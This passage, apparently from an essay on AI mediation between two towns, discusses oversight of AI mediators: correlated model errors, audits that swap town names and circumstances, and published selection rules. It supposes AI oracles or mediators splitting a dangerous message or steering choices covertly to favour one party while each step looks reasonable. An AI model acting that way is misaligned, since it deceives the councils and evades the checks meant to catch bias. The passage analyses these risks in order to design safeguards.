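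The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern among more accurate models. The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models produce very similar texts in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that much of the similarity came from giving the models the same prompt, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Giving each mediator different instructions might therefore widen the range of proposals, but it would not necessarily correct a shared mistake about the law.

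Dividing the work between mediators is riskier than having each do all of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a designer who considers messages longer than five bits unsafe but needs ten bits to identify one of 1,024 answers. The designer might get five bits from each of two oracles. Unless people can check the first answer before running the second oracle, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Similarly, if one mediator chose the options and another the evidence, each choice might look reasonable while the combination steered Birch towards Alder's plan.

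### Published selection rules

A published rule can remove the mediator's discretion. If the rule is to show the five statements with the most support across both towns, anyone who has the voting records can work out what the list should be, and the mediator adds no information of its own. But a rule to show the five "most relevant" statements would restore that discretion, because the model would decide what is relevant. The councils should also choose the rule themselves, before anyone knows which statements it will select.

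Where a rule leaves room for judgement, an auditor can look for favouritism by submitting the same dispute twice, with the towns' names swapped the second time. A mediator that favours Alder by name will choose statements that help whichever town is called Alder. The auditor would need many pairs, since a single difference could be chance. The auditor should also submit them through ordinary accounts so that the vendor can't prepare a special version for the audit.

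The test would not detect a preference for one kind of party. A mediator that favours farmers would help the town with the orchards whichever name it had, and its two lists would match. To detect that preference, the auditor would also have to swap the towns' circumstances, for example by giving the farmers the growing population and the weaker legal case.
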